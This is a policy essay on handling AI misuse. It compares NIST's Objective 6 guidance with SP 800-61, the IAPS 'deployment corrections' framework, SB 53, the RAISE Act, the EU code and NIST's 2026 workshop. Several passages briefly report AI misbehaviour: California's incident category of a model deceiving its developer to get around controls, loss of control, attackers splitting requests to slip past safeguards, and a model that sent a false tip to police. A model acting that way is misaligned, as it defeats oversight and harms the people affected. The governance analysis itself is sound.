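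Vetting researchers in advance would help, and the Institute suggests it for those who get a version of the model with fewer safeguards. But a safe harbor should also protect people who test the public version without asking first. The developer has to judge these testers' intentions afterwards, partly from the conversations its filters flagged.

Some researchers will lose their accounts by mistake, so appeals are important. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work by their co-author Kevin Klyman, who found little information on how developers respond to policy violations or whether they allow appeals. Workshop attendees were also unsure where to report a model's bad behavior, as opposed to an ordinary security vulnerability. A developer could fix that with a clear page on its website.

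## How does it compare with other incident-response practice?

NIST has published guidance on responding to computer security incidents since 1991, so the Institute had a model to work from within its own agency. The current edition is Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues' *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), or SP 800-61 revision 3. It replaced a 2012 edition three months after the second draft of NIST AI 800-1 appeared, and companies can choose whether to follow it.

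Nelson and colleagues wrote mainly for organizations that have been attacked. When a model is misused, often nobody has broken into the developer's systems, and the victims are outside its organization. This difference explains some, but not all, of what Objective 6 leaves out.

### The cybersecurity cycle

Unlike the Institute's glossary, SP 800-61 defines an incident. Its definition, taken from a 2014 federal law, covers events that jeopardize, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system. It also covers violations of the law, security policies or acceptable use policies, and imminent threats of either kind.

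A user who asks a model how to make a toxin doesn't fit the first half of the definition, since the model is running normally and no data has leaked. The second half might cover the request, because the user has broken the developer's rules on acceptable use. The definition probably wasn't written with chatbots in mind, but a developer could borrow it as a better starting point than Practice 7.3.

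Nelson and colleagues organize incident response into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, such as setting policy, understanding the risks and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Organizations apply lessons to all six functions as they learn them. The 2012 edition put the review at the end, which made sense when most incidents were over in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

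When a company finds a possible incident, staff first check that it is real and estimate how severe and urgent it is. They then rank it against other incidents, investigate the cause and preserve the evidence. They also contain the incident so that it doesn't spread, and remove whatever let the attacker in. Recovery ends when the company has met the criteria for ending it and written a report on what happened.

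| Step | SP 800-61 revision 3 | Objective 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Policy, roles, authority to shut systems down | Roles, plans for new kinds of misuse, possibly drills |
| Detection | Software narrows down events for people to review | Much the same |
| Reports from outsiders | A way for third parties to report incidents | The same, plus safe harbors and bounties |
| Ranking | By scope, likely impact, urgency and resources | Not covered |
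| Investigation | Find the root cause and preserve evidence | Not covered |
| Containment and eradication | Criteria for choosing measures, some of them automatic | Stronger safeguards, with more examples in an appendix |
| Recovery | Criteria for starting and ending it, checks on restored systems | Lessons for later releases |
| Notification | Procedures for whom to tell and when | Left to Practice 7.3 |

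Objective 6 compares well in the first three rows, and its safe harbors and bounties go further than SP 800-61. Its most serious gap is probably the lack of a way to rank incidents. In the invented example from the previous section, reviewers confirm about 86 malicious conversations a day, and Objective 6 has no guidance on which to handle first. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how far the attack has progressed, who is behind it and whether the damage can be undone. These factors apply easily to AI. A developer can't take back instructions for growing a pathogen, so that case should come before a fraud that will mostly stop when the account closes.

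Security teams sometimes delay containing an attacker so they can learn more about them. Nelson and colleagues advise discussing this with the legal department first, because the attacker may use the extra time to compromise other systems. Objective 6 doesn't mention this choice, but an AI developer watching a suspicious account faces it too, with other people bearing most of the risk.

Recovery transfers less well to AI misuse. In cybersecurity, it includes restoring systems from clean backups and changing passwords, but a misused model usually still works. The developer may only need to confirm that its fix holds and restore access for innocent users it blocked.

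SP 800-61 isn't a detailed manual either. It says that keeping step-by-step instructions current in a single document is no longer feasible, and it refers readers to playbooks from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks. It sets no deadline for notifying anyone and instead tells organizations to follow the applicable laws. The Institute could have filled several of the gaps in Objective 6 by telling developers to use SP 800-61 where it fits.

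### Deployment corrections

IAPS researchers had already adapted the 2012 edition for AI. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which the Institute cited in its first draft, describes how a developer could restrict a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. The researchers were concerned with catastrophes, such as harm on the scale of millions of deaths, but many of their tools would also work against ordinary misuse.

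The framework has four stages:

- **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, decides what evidence should trigger a response, and settles who has the authority to act. It also arranges fallbacks for customers who would be in danger if the model disappeared.
- **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff watch for the triggers, sort real incidents from false alarms and pass serious cases up to senior managers.
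- **Execution.** The developer alerts government agencies and other companies where relevant, assesses the severity and restricts the model.
- **Recovery and follow-up.** It repairs the model, restores service safely and reviews what happened.

O'Brien and colleagues give five groups of restrictions for the third stage. A developer can block particular users or allow only approved ones. It can limit how often people use the model, for instance by capping prompts per hour. It can remove or filter capabilities. It can prohibit some uses or cut off tools such as web browsing. It can also shut the model down, which may mean taking it off the market, cutting power to the computers that run it, or destroying the model.

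A developer can combine several responses. In one of the paper's examples, the company calls an emergency meeting after clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It limits the model to users whose safety depends on it and moves everyone else back to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. The Institute lists some of the same responses in its appendix but doesn't ask developers to decide in advance what evidence would trigger each one. Without that decision, managers have to argue about the threshold during the emergency, when the company has the most money at stake.

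O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that AI companies consider sharing the authority to trigger a pause, much as Toyota lets any worker on the production line trigger one. They would automate some responses, such as blocking an answer that explains how to make a pathogen, because a person would act too late.

Withdrawing a model entirely gets harder as more customers build on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. A company that withdraws a popular model today could break thousands of products and lose customers to a less careful competitor, which is a good reason to have milder options ready.

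The framework doesn't apply to open-weight models, and the paper recommends that developers of the most capable models keep control over access. That recommendation is much firmer than anything in Objective 6.

### What the law requires

Developers have to follow some reporting rules whether or not they adopt Practice 7.3. The closest comparisons are two state laws on advanced AI, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the federal duty to report child sexual abuse material.

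California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds:

- somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

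California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most misuse is far less severe. The espionage campaign against about 30 organizations probably wouldn't have qualified, had the law been in force. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses largely the same definition but gives developers less time to report incidents.

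The EU's threshold is lower. Under the AI Act, providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for harm must report serious incidents, and they can show that they comply by following the voluntary code. Serious incidents include serious harm to somebody's health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and even a single death that results indirectly from using the model. But a developer that stops a phishing campaign before it does serious harm would normally have nothing to report.

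The federal duty to report child sexual abuse material is the only one of the four that clearly covers everyday misuse. Once online service providers know of apparent material, even a single image, they must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to law enforcement. The law doesn't require companies to search for the material, so a company that never looks may never have to report. A developer that follows Practice 6.1 will find more of it and therefore have to file more reports.

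| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who hears about it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice 7.3 | Misuse, as the developer defines it | None | Incident databases, other developers | No |
| Deployment corrections | A potential catastrophe | Immediately | Government and industry, as relevant | No |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Yes |
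| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | New York State | From 2027 |
| EU code | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The code is voluntary, but the duty to report is not |
| Child sexual abuse material | Apparent material the provider knows about | As soon as reasonably possible | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | Yes |

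None of these rules would normally require a developer to report a thwarted fraud, malware or a failed attempt to make a toxin, so voluntary guidance like Practice 7.3 matters more in these cases than its weak wording suggests.

### NIST's later work

The White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to help bring AI into the standards that incident-response teams use. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on the subject, with separate breakout sessions on attacks against AI systems and on misuse and malfunction.

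Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed dividing AI incidents into two categories. The first covers incidents where AI is the target, such as when somebody steals a model or corrupts its training data. The second covers harm that AI causes through malfunction or misuse. Their examples of misuse include help with a bioweapon and a government using many accounts to run cyberattacks. They planned to update cybersecurity practices for the first category and write new recommendations for the second, focusing on national security and public safety.

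The working definition for the second category requires that AI "caused harm". Read strictly, it excludes attempts that a developer stopped in time, which SP 800-61 would include if the threat were imminent. It also fits poorly with one of the presenters' examples, training an uncensored copy of a model, because the harm may only come later.

Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, distinguished incidents in which AI is the victim from those in which it deceives people or multiplies an attacker's efforts. Nelson marked only the first role as meeting the working definition that NIST shares with CISA, and also asked what guidance would suit incidents where only the attacker uses AI. Organizations attacked this way can follow SP 800-61 as they would after any other attack, but it wasn't written for the company whose model the attacker used.

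McGregor, who directs the AI Incident Database, suggested treating misuse of a hosted model as a security incident when somebody gets the model to fulfill a request it isn't supposed to fulfill. Developers could then hand many cases to their existing security teams. This definition works less well when an attacker splits a job into innocent-looking requests, each of which the model is supposed to answer, and it doesn't cover open-weight models.

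More than 400 people took part in the workshop, which led to a report, IR 8621, in November 2026. The announcement, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), uses "super intelligence" (SI) where NIST had earlier written "AI". According to NIST's summary, the report examines current practice, gaps in preparedness and response, and who is responsible for what. The main areas for future work are updating SP 800-61 and exploring new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. NIST also lists monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

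Objective 6 left several of these same gaps open almost two years earlier. "Exploring new resources" sounds less definite than the recommendations NIST planned in May, though that may only be because the bulletin is short. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) covers AI agents that take significant actions without instruction, rather than people misusing models.

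### How fast should reports be?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, also presented at the workshop. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one. Information sharing is a continuing exchange that lets developers, researchers and governments learn from one another. Incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority within a set time. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it, starting as soon as someone identifies it.

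Under the Forum's distinction between information sharing and incident reporting, Practice 7.3 is mostly about information sharing, despite its title, "Report misuse incidents". It names no public authority and sets no deadline, so the Institute never really asked for incident reporting in the sense that regulators use.

The Frontier Model Forum warned against deadlines that leave too little time for thorough analysis, against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a duty to report, and against treating a reporting mandate as a substitute for the ability to respond. Its founders would have to meet the deadlines themselves, so they have an interest in longer ones. The concern about short deadlines is still reasonable, because in the first few days a developer may not know who the attacker was or whether the model's help made any difference, and writing the report may occupy the people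 who are needed to stop the attack.

Prompt reporting lets other people act on the warning. Victims can check their systems, the police can preserve evidence, and other developers can look for the same attack on their own models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's task force on advanced AI said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force then put an official in charge of designing a process for doing so. Voluntary reports are unlikely to be as fast, because a candid account of what failed and when the company knew can help somebody sue the company.

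A developer can meet a short deadline without rushing its analysis. Under the EU code, the developer first sends what it knows, then updates the authorities at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. SP 800-61 similarly mentions an initial notification followed by regular updates. The first notice could be a few lines long, and the developer can correct any errors later, as long as the authorities don't punish honest mistakes. I would add such a deadline to Practice 7.3 for severe misuse and leave minor cases to periodic summaries.

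The effect of a deadline also depends on when it starts to run. Hoefer describes a case that did not involve misuse, in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and they complained of a delay of about two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, would have shortened the delay by a few days at most, while better monitoring might have shortened it by weeks.
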